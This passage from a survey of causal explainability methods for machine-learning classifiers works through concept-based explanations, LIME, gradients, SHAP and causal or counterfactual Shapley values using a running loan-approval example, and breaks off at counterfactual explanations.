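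Sokol and Flach also distinguish functional understanding, which is enough to use a thing, from structural understanding, which covers how and why it works. Knowing that flipping a switch turns on the light is functional understanding, while someone who knows that the switch closes a circuit has structural understanding and can apply it to other electrical devices. Functional understanding is enough for the loan applicant, but an engineer who has to repair the model needs structural understanding.

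A useful higher-level description may not always exist. Marr thought that some phenomena depend on so many simultaneous processes that the interaction is "its own simplest description", and Zerilli counts deep networks among them. The loan model is an exception, but for a network that recognises faces, researchers have to propose a vocabulary and find out how much of the network's behaviour that vocabulary captures.

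### Features, concepts and components

When a network classifies photographs, an explanation in terms of features refers to pixels. A single pixel explains very little, so tools usually colour in the regions that mattered most. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) applied one such tool, Grad-CAM, to photographs of a woman and a man that a network had labelled "young". It highlighted the area around the woman's eyes and, to their surprise, the man's chin. The coloured map doesn't show what about his chin made him look young.

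An explanation in terms of concepts might be "she has no grey hair". This is easy to understand and to dispute, but grey hair isn't one of the network's inputs, so someone has to connect the phrase to pixels or activations. An explanation in terms of internal components would refer to particular units or patterns of activation. These are part of the network, and researchers can test them directly by changing them, but these components have no names.

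TCAV, a method that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, connects concepts to components. It takes the activations at one layer for images with and without a concept, and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. The TCAV score is the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a given label. A TCAV score of 0.9 for "smiling" and "attractive" would mean that the step raises the network's score for "attractive" in 90% of images, not that a smile changes the label in 90% of them.

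### A causal model over concepts

Bjøru and colleagues wanted explanations that use everyday concepts and show what would change a classifier's label. They tested their four-step method on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each marked yes or no for 40 attributes such as "smiling". They trained one classifier to label faces as young or not, and another as attractive or not. Both were right more than 80% of the time.

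1. *Choose a vocabulary.* For each classifier, they took the attributes that correlated most strongly with its target. The vocabulary for age included gender, grey hair, glasses, makeup and youth itself.
2. *Assume causal links.* A program looked for dependences among the concepts, and a language model decided which way each arrow should point. In the resulting graph, age affects grey hair and glasses. The researchers also overruled the data in places. Age and gender are correlated in CelebA, but they judged the correlation spurious and made the two independent.
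3. *Intervene on a concept.* A second network redraws the photograph with the new concept values and tries to leave everything else alone. The classifier then labels the redrawn photograph.
4. *Estimate the probability of sufficiency.* This is the probability that the change would have been enough to produce the other label, given everything observed about the actual case.

Changing one concept may change others, so the last step has to cover several possible photographs. In simplified notation,

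PS = Σ P(z* | the change, the actual case) × I(z*),

where z* runs over the possible values of the affected concepts, and I(z*) is 1 if the classifier gives the redrawn photograph the other label and 0 if it doesn't.

One of their examples is a young woman with makeup and neither grey hair nor glasses. Would the classifier have called her old if she had been old? The answer depends partly on whether she would have gone grey. In their causal model, 77.4% of people never go grey, 15.1% do so if they are old and male, 7.1% if they are old, and the few others follow rarer patterns. Her lack of grey hair now rules out only the 0.1% who are grey at any age. Her chance of grey hair in old age comes to about 7%, whereas the same calculation for a young man gives about 22%. (The low figures reflect how few of the celebrities have grey hair.)

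The classifier labelled her old in the redrawn photographs that had grey hair, glasses or both, but young in the one that made her old without adding either. The probability of sufficiency is therefore the probability that she would have at least one of the two if she were old, which the causal model puts at 0.121. Treating the concepts as independent gives zero, because ageing then never brings grey hair or glasses. Every causal model that fits the data and the assumed graph gives an answer between 0.121 and 0.138, so the choice of equations hardly matters here. Bjøru and colleagues warn that for rare cases the range can run from 0 to 1, and two models that fit the same data could then support opposite explanations.

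She was an exception. Across the test photographs that the classifier had called young, making a young person old was sufficient with probability 0.972. That is reassuring but explains little, since anyone would hope that the classifier calls people young because they are young. The other concepts are more informative. Adding grey hair was sufficient with probability 0.318, adding glasses with probability 0.002, and removing makeup almost never. Grey hair mattered far more for men (0.580) than for women (0.181), which might lead a developer to look for bias.

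For the attractiveness classifier, they compared these probabilities with TCAV scores. The table gives some of the results for changing the label from "not attractive" to "attractive". The probabilities are for young people only.

| Change | Women: sufficiency | Women: TCAV | Men: sufficiency | Men: TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.011 | 0.214 | 0.011 |
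| Remove a big nose | 0.574 | 0.745 | 0.147 | 0.714 |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.660 | 0.306 | 0.646 |

Some disagreement is expected, because a change can push the score in the right direction without changing the label. That could explain the first row but not the second, where TCAV implies that removing arched eyebrows almost never pushes the score in the right direction, yet redrawing men without them changed the label about a fifth of the time. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV's direction for arched eyebrows also picks up traits that often accompany them, whereas the redrawn photographs change only the eyebrows.

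This is plausible, but the redrawn photographs have problems too. The generator represents age only as "young" or "old", so it may make a person who is nearly old look younger while it changes something else, and the explanation would then name the wrong concept. Drawing a five o'clock shadow on young women changed their label to "attractive" with probability 0.139. That may be a real quirk of the classifier or a side effect of the redrawing, and we can't tell which from the probability alone. The researchers present the system as a proof of concept. They checked the generator by looking at samples of its output, but didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone.

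### Imitating the model with concepts

In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to imitate a fraud detector and left the detector itself unchanged. Most of them worked at Feedzai, a company that detects financial fraud, and they chose this design because explanations there have to be quick and must not make the detector less accurate.

The imitator first estimates a background value for each concept from the input. It then follows a causal graph to compute each concept from its background value and the concepts that cause it, and finally computes the detector's score. To explain a case, it sets one concept to "present" or "absent" and reports how much the score changes. For one transaction, "suspicious device" had the largest effect, and the lack of a good customer history made other suspicious concepts more likely.

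They tested the method on identifying warblers in 11,788 photographs of birds and on detecting fraud in a private set of about 5.5 million online purchases. From the purchases, they kept only the cases that the fraud system classified with the least confidence. They measured fidelity as 100% minus the average gap between the imitator's score and the original's. Versions with fixed causal strengths reached 94.3% on the birds and 96.6% on a neural network for fraud, while a rival concept-based imitator without causal links reached 93.9% and 96.2%. Versions whose causal strengths varied from case to case reached 98.8% and 99.3%.

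The last two figures are less impressive than they look because those versions receive the original model's score as an input. A high fidelity score is also easy to get. About 13% of the birds are warblers, so if the original's average score is close to that share, an imitator that always answered 0 would score roughly 87%. The imitators correctly identified the concepts about 75% of the time for birds and 82% for fraud.

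A high score also doesn't guarantee that an explanation identifies the right causes, because fidelity here means agreement on unaltered test cases. The steady-job rule would also score well. DiConStruct changes concepts inside the imitator, so the result shows what the imitator depends on. Bjøru and colleagues run the original classifier on an altered photograph, which is slower and relies on the generator, but the result comes from the original model.

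A smaller problem is that Moreira and colleagues call the change in score a total effect, but describe calculating it with the other concepts' predictions held fixed. That would leave out any effect that passes through another concept, and capturing those effects was most of the reason for using a causal graph.

### When the right word is missing

Both methods can produce explanations only in the vocabulary they start with. Suppose someone explains the loan model with a vocabulary that contains "has a steady job" but not "has savings". A generator trained on past forms will fill in typical forms for people with a job, and 90% of those forms show savings. The model approves the forms that show savings, so the method reports that having a job is sufficient for approval with a probability of about 0.9, even though the job entry has no effect on the model.

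If jobs produce savings, the report is roughly right about the effect of getting a job but still wrong about the form. If jobs and savings both come from family background, the report is wrong about both the effect and the form, because a new job would not change her savings. The method would give the same figure in either case. A reader could not tell from the result that a concept is missing, and a fidelity check would show 90% agreement.

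The classifier that tells cows from camels by their backgrounds would cause the same problem. If the vocabulary consists of horns, humps and hooves, a generator trained mostly on images of humps in deserts may add sand along with the hump. The explanation "It has a hump" would then be definite and easy to understand but false, because the classifier was responding to the sand. Bjøru and colleagues warn that when two concepts occur together and only one has a name, the generator may learn a mixture of the two, and the mixture's effect is then attributed to the named one. The risk is greater when the classifier and the generator are trained on the same photographs, as theirs were.

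Moreira and colleagues' method requires a complete set of concepts, and they admit that many tasks won't meet this condition. Checking how well the concepts alone predict the model's score is a partial test of completeness, but the loan example shows that a good substitute for a missing concept can hide the gap. Bjøru and colleagues advise against choosing concepts according to what *ought* to guide the classifier, since that could hide the behaviour an auditor is looking for. They suggest that programs that search a network's activations for recurring patterns could find concepts nobody had thought of, though a person would still have to work out what each pattern meant.

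The choice of concepts affects an explanation even when no necessary concept is missing. If "young" is the only concept, its whole effect on the label counts as direct. If "grey hair" and "glasses" are added, part of that effect passes through them and counts as indirect. With enough concepts to describe every visible sign of age, the direct effect of "young" falls to zero, but its total effect stays the same. Two teams using different concepts could therefore disagree completely about the direct importance of age and both be right, which is a good reason to report total effects.

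### Can an explanation leave out the parts?

Neither method provides information about the units inside the network. Zerilli argues that explanations often do not need such detail, at least when they are meant to let people judge whether a decision was justified.

The argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict a thing's behaviour. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, the design stance uses knowledge of how the parts are meant to work, and the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Assuming that a chess computer wants to win and knows the rules is a far easier way to predict its next move than tracing the current through its circuits. Zerilli applies the intentional stance to classifiers. A well-known network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and we could explain its output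 by saying it believed that snow meant a wolf. Zerilli claims that talking this way is worthwhile if it makes a network's behaviour easier to predict, but doesn't claim that networks literally have beliefs.

On this view, an explanation must be brief enough to grasp and must predict what the system will do. Part of the argument is that the kind of explanation we accept from people should normally be enough from machines that take over their roles. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most members, and they don't ask for brain scans. Zerilli allows exceptions, including when an explanation predicts badly, a system malfunctions, or a correlation makes no sense on its face. For example, a medical system might link asthma to recovery from pneumonia, when the likely reason is that doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively.

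According to Zerilli, Cynthia Rudin and others take the opposing view that an intelligible explanation should rest on a fuller one that is faithful to the model's computation. Some philosophers go further and require explanations to be "ontic", meaning that they cite things that really exist in the system. Zerilli replies that simplifying an explanation doesn't in itself make it misleading.

That seems right, but predictive accuracy is too weak a test if it is measured only on ordinary cases. Zerilli asks for predictions that are significantly better than chance and at least as good as those that human decision-makers' explanations allow. "It believes that people with steady jobs repay their loans" could easily pass. Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which an explanation cites race although the model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race. Zerilli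 calls this explanation somewhat misleading but valuable as long as it predicts the scores. It might well be valuable to someone studying discrimination, but it would not tell a prisoner whether an error in his criminal record had raised his score.

Elsewhere Zerilli says that justifying an action requires knowing that the factors cited were in fact operative. This stricter condition matters most, and it is causal. An explanation can leave out the hidden units, but whatever it names must affect the output. "Snow" meets this condition even if no single unit in the network stands for snow, while "steady job" does not. Rudin's demand for a fuller account makes more sense for engineers, who can't repair a belief that is only a way of describing the system.

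### What people do with explanations

Experiments can test whether an explanation uses terms its recipient understands. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) tested explanations of a program that had learned by trial and reward to play a simplified StarCraft II, a game of building armies and fighting. They drew a causal graph by hand, linking four actions to nine variables such as the number of barracks, and a learning procedure estimated the strength of each link.

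To explain an action, their system follows the causal chain from the action to the goal and reports only the beginning and the end. To explain why the program didn't do something else, it compares the two chains. Asked why the program built a supply depot and not barracks, it answered that more depots were desirable because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings. (This is close to Zerilli's intentional style, although a causal model lies behind it.)

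The researchers recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched clips of the game. The first group got no explanations, the second was told which relevant variable an action was likely to increase, the third got the causal explanations, and the fourth got more detailed causal explanations that included smaller actions. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the program's next move. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

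The group without explanations averaged 8.53, barely above that. The relevant-variable group averaged 8.97, the causal group 10.90 and the detailed causal group 10.20. The causal group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable group (p = 0.034). The detailed causal group didn't differ significantly from any other group. So the extra detail brought no measurable benefit, though groups of 30 are too small to show that it did harm.

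Participants found the causal explanations more complete, more satisfying and more sufficient in detail than the relevant-variable ones, but they didn't report significantly better understanding. The causal explanations also didn't significantly increase trust, perhaps because the program wasn't a trustworthy player, as Madumal and colleagues suggest. The study doesn't show that causation itself helped, because the relevant-variable explanations already made causal claims, such as "This action is likely to increase that variable." The causal explanations added the link to a goal.

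Scores on a prediction task are more trustworthy than people's reports of their own understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood devices such as zippers, locks and helicopters. Most rated their understanding highly, then lowered their ratings after trying to write out step by step how the device worked. Psychologists call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. People can also accept a definite cause too readily. Robert Thorstad and Phillip Wolff had a man in a lift wave his hands apart just as a hidden accomplice pressed the button to open the doors. Most passengers later said he had opened the doors, although many were less sure on reflection.

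The same gap appears with AI systems. Greta Warren and colleagues (2023) had people use a program that predicted whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. Some saw causal explanations ("John was over the limit because he drank many units") and others saw counterfactual ones ("he would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer"). People who saw the counterfactual explanations reported more satisfaction and trust, but both groups improved by the same amount at predicting the program's answers.

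People also think of causes that aren't in the explanation. If they hear that someone who drank six units was over the limit, they may remember that a full stomach slows the absorption of alcohol and hesitate to apply the rule to the next drinker. Psychologists have found this effect in many kinds of causal reasoning. An explanation can therefore cite the right cause in plain words and still not help people make predictions if it leaves out whether the background conditions were met.

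## Feature attribution scores and their causal versions

A feature attribution method gives each input feature of a model a score for one output. The features might be the entries on a form, the words in an email or the patches of a photograph. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls this approach extremely popular. Its appeal is that the scores are definite, software can produce them for almost any model, and nobody has to choose a vocabulary of concepts first. Whether the scores are causal depends mostly on what a method does with the features it leaves out.

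The loan model is small enough that a reader can check the scores by hand. Suppose an approved applicant has a job and savings, so J = 1 and S = 1. The model's output for her is 1, and its average output is 0.5 because it approves half of all applicants. Most of the methods below divide the difference of 0.5 between her two entries.

### Fitting a simple model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A complicated function often looks nearly straight over a small enough range, so LIME describes the model around one input with a weighted sum. It works in five steps:

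1. Rewrite the input as a list of recognisable parts, each either present (1) or absent (0). For an image, the parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random. A removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
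5. Fit a linear model g, using only a few of the parts, that makes the weighted error Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible. The coefficients of g are the scores.

For the approved applicant, removing entries in every combination gives four forms, and the model returns 1 whenever the savings entry remains. The formula g = 0 × J + 1 × S fits all four exactly, so the job scores 0 and savings score 1. The weights make no difference here, though they usually would.

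LIME can reveal that a model makes correct predictions for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The words behind one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. This problem was not visible from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

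They also describe two limits. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, which a list of present and absent patches can't express. A straight line may also fit badly even close to the input, though the software can measure and report the fit.

### Gradients

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented a faster method for images, the saliency map. The gradient of a label's score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel's value changes slightly. A saliency map shows the size of this gradient at every pixel.

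In the loan network, a slight increase in J raises both hidden units equally, but their effects on the output cancel, so the gradient for J is 0. The gradient for S is 1. The gradients therefore account for the cancellation, which could mislead someone reading the calculation line by line.

Gradients describe only tiny changes, however. Suppose that another lender's model takes savings in pounds, and that its output climbs steeply from 0 to 1 around £1,000 and is flat everywhere else. For an applicant with £5,000 the gradient is 0, as if her savings hadn't mattered. Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, gets round this by starting from a baseline input x′ and following a straight line to the actual input x:

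score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average gradient for i along the line)

With a baseline of £0, the line crosses the climb at £1,000, so savings get a score of 1. The score is 0 if the baseline is £2,000, because the model would also have approved an applicant with that amount. Both scores are right, because the baseline acts as the contrast in a why-question. A user who doesn't know which baseline the software used therefore can't interpret the score.

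### Sharing out the difference

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to divide a group's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. In SHAP the players are features. Let v(T) be the output to expect if only the features in a set T are known. With no features known, v is the average output. Reveal the features one at a time, and credit each with the change in v when its turn comes. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order. For n features,

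φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T that does not contain feature i, and |T| is the number of features in T. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. With two features, both fractions are ½. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so in practice software often has to approximate.

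Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores plus the model's average output must equal the output being explained. An absent feature must score zero. And if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. They call this last property "consistency". It compares two models, whereas consistency elsewhere in XAI usually concerns several explanations of one model. LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, but Lundberg and Lee found weights that make the same kind of regression produce them.

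This theorem takes v as given, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, so it doesn't settle which scores are correct. The lender's model can't process an incomplete form, so to calculate v({J}), someone has to decide what to put in the savings box.

### Two ways to fill in the blank

Lundberg and Lee define v by conditioning, which means filling in the blank with values typical of people who share the known features. For the approved applicant:

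- v(nothing) = 0.5
- v({J}) = 0.9, because 90% of people with a job have savings
- v({S}) = 1
- v({J, S}) = 1

The scores are then

φ_J = ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.2

φ_S = ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3

The job gets two-fifths of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. These numbers measure how much each entry should change someone's guess about the output. That is useful to someone guessing from an incomplete form, but it isn't what most people mean when they ask what the decision was based on.

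The other way is to break the correlation and fill in the blank with the savings entry of an applicant chosen at random from the whole table. Now v({J}) = 0.5, because knowing about the job makes no difference to what goes in the savings box. The other values stay the same, so

φ_J = ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

φ_S = ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

These scores measure what typing in an entry does to the output.

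SHAP's original definition used conditional values. These are hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximated them by assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to breaking the correlation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. In their example, two inputs are always equal and the function copies one of them. When both inputs are 1, conditioning gives each a score of 0.25, even though the function ignores one of them. They wrote the paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by following its definition more closely.

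### Is attribution only correlational?

Critics often say that attribution methods find correlations rather than causes. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed 51 publications and found that a sizeable group treats the lack of causality as a major limitation of explainable AI. Pearl places conventional machine learning on the lowest rung of his "ladder of causation", where a system only observes which things occur together.

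That may be a fair description of how a model learns about the world, but someone explaining the model can do more than observe it. When LIME deletes a word and runs the classifier again, it performs an experiment. Janzing and colleagues make the point precise by using separate variables for a person's true features and for the values that go into the algorithm. The true features may influence one another in ways nobody knows. The values that go into the algorithm cause its output, and this is the only causal fact the calculation needs. If someone sets the inputs in T to x_T and leaves the rest alone, then

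E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[ f(x_T, X_rest) ]

where X_rest follows its usual distribution, whatever x_T is. The right-hand side is exactly the v that gave 0 and 0.5. Those scores therefore summarise interventions on the model, much like a clerk changing one box on a form. They don't describe interventions on the applicant's life. The critics are right about the conditional scores, and right that neither set shows whether savings make people repay their loans.

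A stronger objection, which *Causal SHAP* (2025) gives as a reason to change v, is that breaking correlations produces inputs that never occur. The model's output on such inputs might be an accident of training. But testing them is probably justified because, as with the auditor's test form, they may be the only way to find out which entry the model uses. The case for such tests is weaker with photographs full of grey patches, because the classifier may react to the grey itself.

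Readers must still infer a lot from even a sound causal score. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) lists what people look for when they explain behaviour, including how the actor saw the situation and why it saw it that way. Each of the many explanation methods the paper examines leaves out at least one of these components, and people may guess the missing part wrongly. In the paper's running example, debris covers a self-driving car's camera, and the car mistakes a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign. A map highlighting the sign would be correct, but a viewer could easily conclude that the car had read the sign properly.

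### Bringing the applicant's world into the score

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) argues that scores which break the correlation between features capture only direct effects, so a root cause that works through other features gets too little credit. The paper keeps Shapley's formula but defines v by intervening on people's actual features. If jobs produce savings, 90% of people given jobs will have savings. Then v({J}) = 0.9, and the scores are 0.2 for jobs and 0.3 for savings, the same as with conditioning. If family background produces both jobs and savings, only 50% of people given jobs will have savings, and the scores are 0 and 0.5. Conditioning ignores what causes the correlation, so it gives 0.2 and 0.3 in both cases and matches the causal scores only in the first.

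A worked example in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) has the same structure, in which X influences M and M influences Y. Both methods give each feature a score of 0.25 in a prediction of Y from X and M. They give different results when a feature is an effect of the predicted variable. In a prediction of M from X and Y, seeing that Y is 1 gives v({Y}) = 0.889, whereas setting Y to 1 gives 0.75, because setting Y doesn't change what we should believe about X.

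These scores take a lot of computation. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), which uses another name for them, notes that the number of possible interventions doubles with every added feature. They also require someone to know what causes what. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which measures a feature's importance while intervening on the other features, also needs a causal model. *Causal SHAP* gets its causal graph by running a search program, the PC algorithm, on the data. In its standard form, that algorithm assumes there are no hidden common causes, so it would rule out the family-background world without any evidence against it.

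Scores of this kind can also mislead when they are used to explain a single decision. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022), on changes in the performance of large computer systems, argues that they describe average effects and can't explain an individual change. In the world where jobs produce savings, a rejected applicant with a job and no savings has v({J}) = 0.9 and v({S}) = v({J, S}) = 0, so the job scores 0.2 and savings score −0.7. The job counts in her favour because jobs usually lead to savings. But if people come in the three types assumed earlier, she is someone who never saves, and her job did not help her application.

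### Scores for a single case

Lee and colleagues designed their scores for this situation. They start with a "why query", which names the outcome, the variables the explanation may cite and the facts observed about the case. They then define three quantities.

The *natural total effect* (NTE) of a set of variables Z compares what happened with what would have happened if Z had taken the values of someone chosen at random:

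NTE(Z) = E[ Y with Z as it was − Y with Z taken from a random person ]

Everything else in the person's background stays fixed, and the causal model determines any effects of the change. The random person replaces a hand-picked baseline. The definition covers sets of variables to handle backup causes, like the rain and the sprinkler.

The *generalized direct effect* (GDE) is what one variable X adds to a set: GDE_Z(X) = NTE(Z and X together) − NTE(Z).

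The *counterfactual Shapley value* is the average of a variable's generalized direct effects over all orders.

For the approved applicant, suppose we know that she would have no savings without her job. Half of all applicants have no job. If she took the job status of a random applicant, she would lose her job, her savings and her approval half the time, so NTE({J}) = 0.5. Half of all applicants have no savings, so NTE({S}) = 0.5. Replacing both entries also costs her the approval half the time, because only savings count, so NTE({J, S}) = 0.5. Therefore

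φ_J = ½ × (0.5 − 0) + ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.25

φ_S = ½ × (0.5 − 0) + ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.25

The lender wouldn't normally know that her savings came from her job. Under the earlier assumption about types, there is a 1/9 chance that she would have had savings without the job. NTE({J}) then falls to 4/9, and the scores become about 0.22 for the job and 0.28 for savings. Under other equations that fit the same table, her savings certainly came from the job, so the lender can conclude only that the job's score lies between 0.22 and 0.25.

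| How the score is calculated | J and S if jobs produce savings | J and S if family background produces both | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in blanks from correlated data | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3 | How much does this entry help someone guess the output? |
| Break the correlation | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | What does typing in this entry do to the output? |
| Intervene on people's features | 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 0.5 | What does this feature do for people on average? |
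| Counterfactual Shapley value | 0.25, 0.25 (or 0.22, 0.28) | 0, 0.5 | What did this feature do for this applicant? |

The job's score of 0.25 is harder to understand than the two numbers it averages, which are the job's total effect (0.5) and its effect once the savings entry has been replaced (0). An applicant needs the first number to learn whether having a job helped her and the second to learn whether the model used the job entry, and she can't learn either from the average. Averaging over orders is a fair way to divide winnings, but it isn't obvious that an explanation needs to divide anything.

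### What Lee and colleagues require of a score

*Causal admissibility* requires a variable to score zero if, in every situation that fits the observed facts, changing it could not have changed the outcome, whatever values the other variables took. Lee and colleagues give the example of a flu shot that never causes flu and prevents it in 90% of people. Alice gets the shot and catches flu anyway. Methods that average over the population give the shot a score of −0.81, because it usually prevents flu. Its counterfactual score is zero, because Alice would have caught flu without it too.

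A method that scored every variable zero would always be admissible. The requirement of *explanatory power* excludes such a method, because it demands a non-zero score for a variable whenever some admissible method would give it one. Counterfactual Shapley values almost always meet this requirement, but they can fail when a variable's effects average to exactly zero, as can happen when its total effect is positive and its direct effect is equally negative. Reporting the variance of the effects along with their average solves this problem, but adds a second number for each variable.

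*Normality* means that a rarer cause should get a larger score, other things being equal. If a forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, people blame the lightning. If lightning has a 1% chance of occurring and oxygen a 99% chance of being present, the formula gives lightning a score of 0.985 and oxygen 0.005.

Lee and colleagues prove that their values meet the three requirements, with explanatory power in the "almost always" form, and conclude that no earlier method does. They list LIME as causally admissible, but in one of their examples, about sleep and exam scores, they say that LIME gives a non-zero score to something that made no difference.

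Normality also suits some purposes better than others. If 99% of applicants had savings, an approved applicant's savings would score only 0.01, even though the model used nothing else. Such a low score may be reasonable for someone who wants to know what was unusual about a case, but it could lead an auditor to overlook the only entry that affects the decision.

### Coloured digits and smiling celebrities

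Lee and colleagues tested the scores on images whose causal model they had built, so they knew the correct answers. They compared their values with conditional Shapley values and with interventional Shapley values, which average over the population.

In the first test they coloured handwritten digits so that the hue was strongly correlated with the digit. Higher digits had stronger colours, and zeros were white. They trained a standard classifier on the coloured images and a robust one on grey versions. On 60,000 images of the same kind, the standard classifier was 100% accurate and the robust one was 99.4% accurate. When the researchers shifted the hues, the robust classifier's accuracy stayed at 99.4% but the standard one's fell to 18.1%, so the standard classifier had clearly relied on hue.

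Conditional Shapley values were the same for both classifiers because they depend only on a model's behaviour on inputs that actually occur, and both classifiers were nearly always right on those inputs. Interventional values for hue were correctly zero for the robust classifier, but for the standard classifier they also attributed some of the output to hue for the white zeros, which have no hue to change. Counterfactual values for hue were zero for the robust classifier. For the white zeros, they were a range that included zero. This is compatible with the right answer, but Lee and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the method correctly assigns no attribution.

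The second test used CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs, and classifiers that detect an open mouth. In the causal model, 90% of people open their mouths exactly when they smile, 5% always have them closed and 5% always have them open. One classifier learned from data with this correlation, and the other from data reweighted to remove it. In one photograph, the actor Ryan Gosling smiles with his mouth closed. The causal model therefore treats him as one of the 5% whose mouths are always closed, so his smile had no effect on his mouth and should score zero for the reweighted classifier. The conditional and interventional methods gave it a positive score. The counterfactual score was indistinguishable from zero for the reweighted classifier and positive for the standard one.

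They repeated this with 20 photographs for each of the four combinations of smile (present or absent) and mouth (open or closed). Where the smile and the mouth didn't match, the signs of the counterfactual scores distinguished the two classifiers (p < 0.001). The other methods generally failed to distinguish them. This is good evidence that the scores behave as designed, but it comes from only 80 photographs and a world whose equations the researchers wrote. They present the results as agreeing with human intuition, but they relied on their own intuition and did not test any participants.

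Outside such a test, nobody has the equations, and observational data alone can't replace them, so users have to supply a causal graph. Lee and colleagues then train two neural networks that fit the graph and the data, one to minimize the score and the other to maximize it, which gives a range. If the graph is wrong, the range may be wrong too.

### Testing saliency maps by scrambling the model

An ordinary image classifier has no correct map to compare with, and a map that outlines the object in a photograph looks convincing whether or not the classifier used the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a weaker test that needs no correct map. A network's parameters hold what it has learned, so an explanation of the network ought to change when they are replaced with random numbers. They randomized all the layers at once, one layer after another,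 and single layers while the rest stayed the same. Another version compares a network trained on the real labels with one trained on shuffled labels.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, are insensitive to both the model's parameters and the training data. Guided backpropagation alters the gradients as it carries them back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all the methods that do not alter the gradients respond to scrambled parameters.

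*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests that these failures are less serious than they looked, arguing that the results depend on the images. If a photograph contains a single object, maps of a trained network and a randomized one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a randomized network. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed the modified test.

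The two-object design is also more informative, because the researchers know which object the label depends on. Scrambling shows only that a map responds to the parameters in some way. A program that turned the parameters into a random pattern of colours would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the scrambling test to check a new image classifier, and took the low similarity between the maps before and after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't show that much, because a map can respond to the model and still give weight to something the model ignores. If the lender replaced its network with one that copies J instead of S, the conditional Shapley values for the approved applicant would change from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.2, but the entry that the model ignores would get 0.2 both times.

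## Counterfactual cases and actual causes

A counterfactual explanation describes to a rejected loan applicant a slightly different application that the model would have approved. She may find this more useful than a list of scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way for lenders to explain decisions without revealing how their models work. In their example, someone who earns £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

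Counterfactual explanations were proposed to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. These aims need different information.

### Searching for the nearest approval

The method takes the applicant's form x and a desired output y′, and looks for the form x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and the second penalises forms that are far from hers. The software solves the problem with a low λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

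d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

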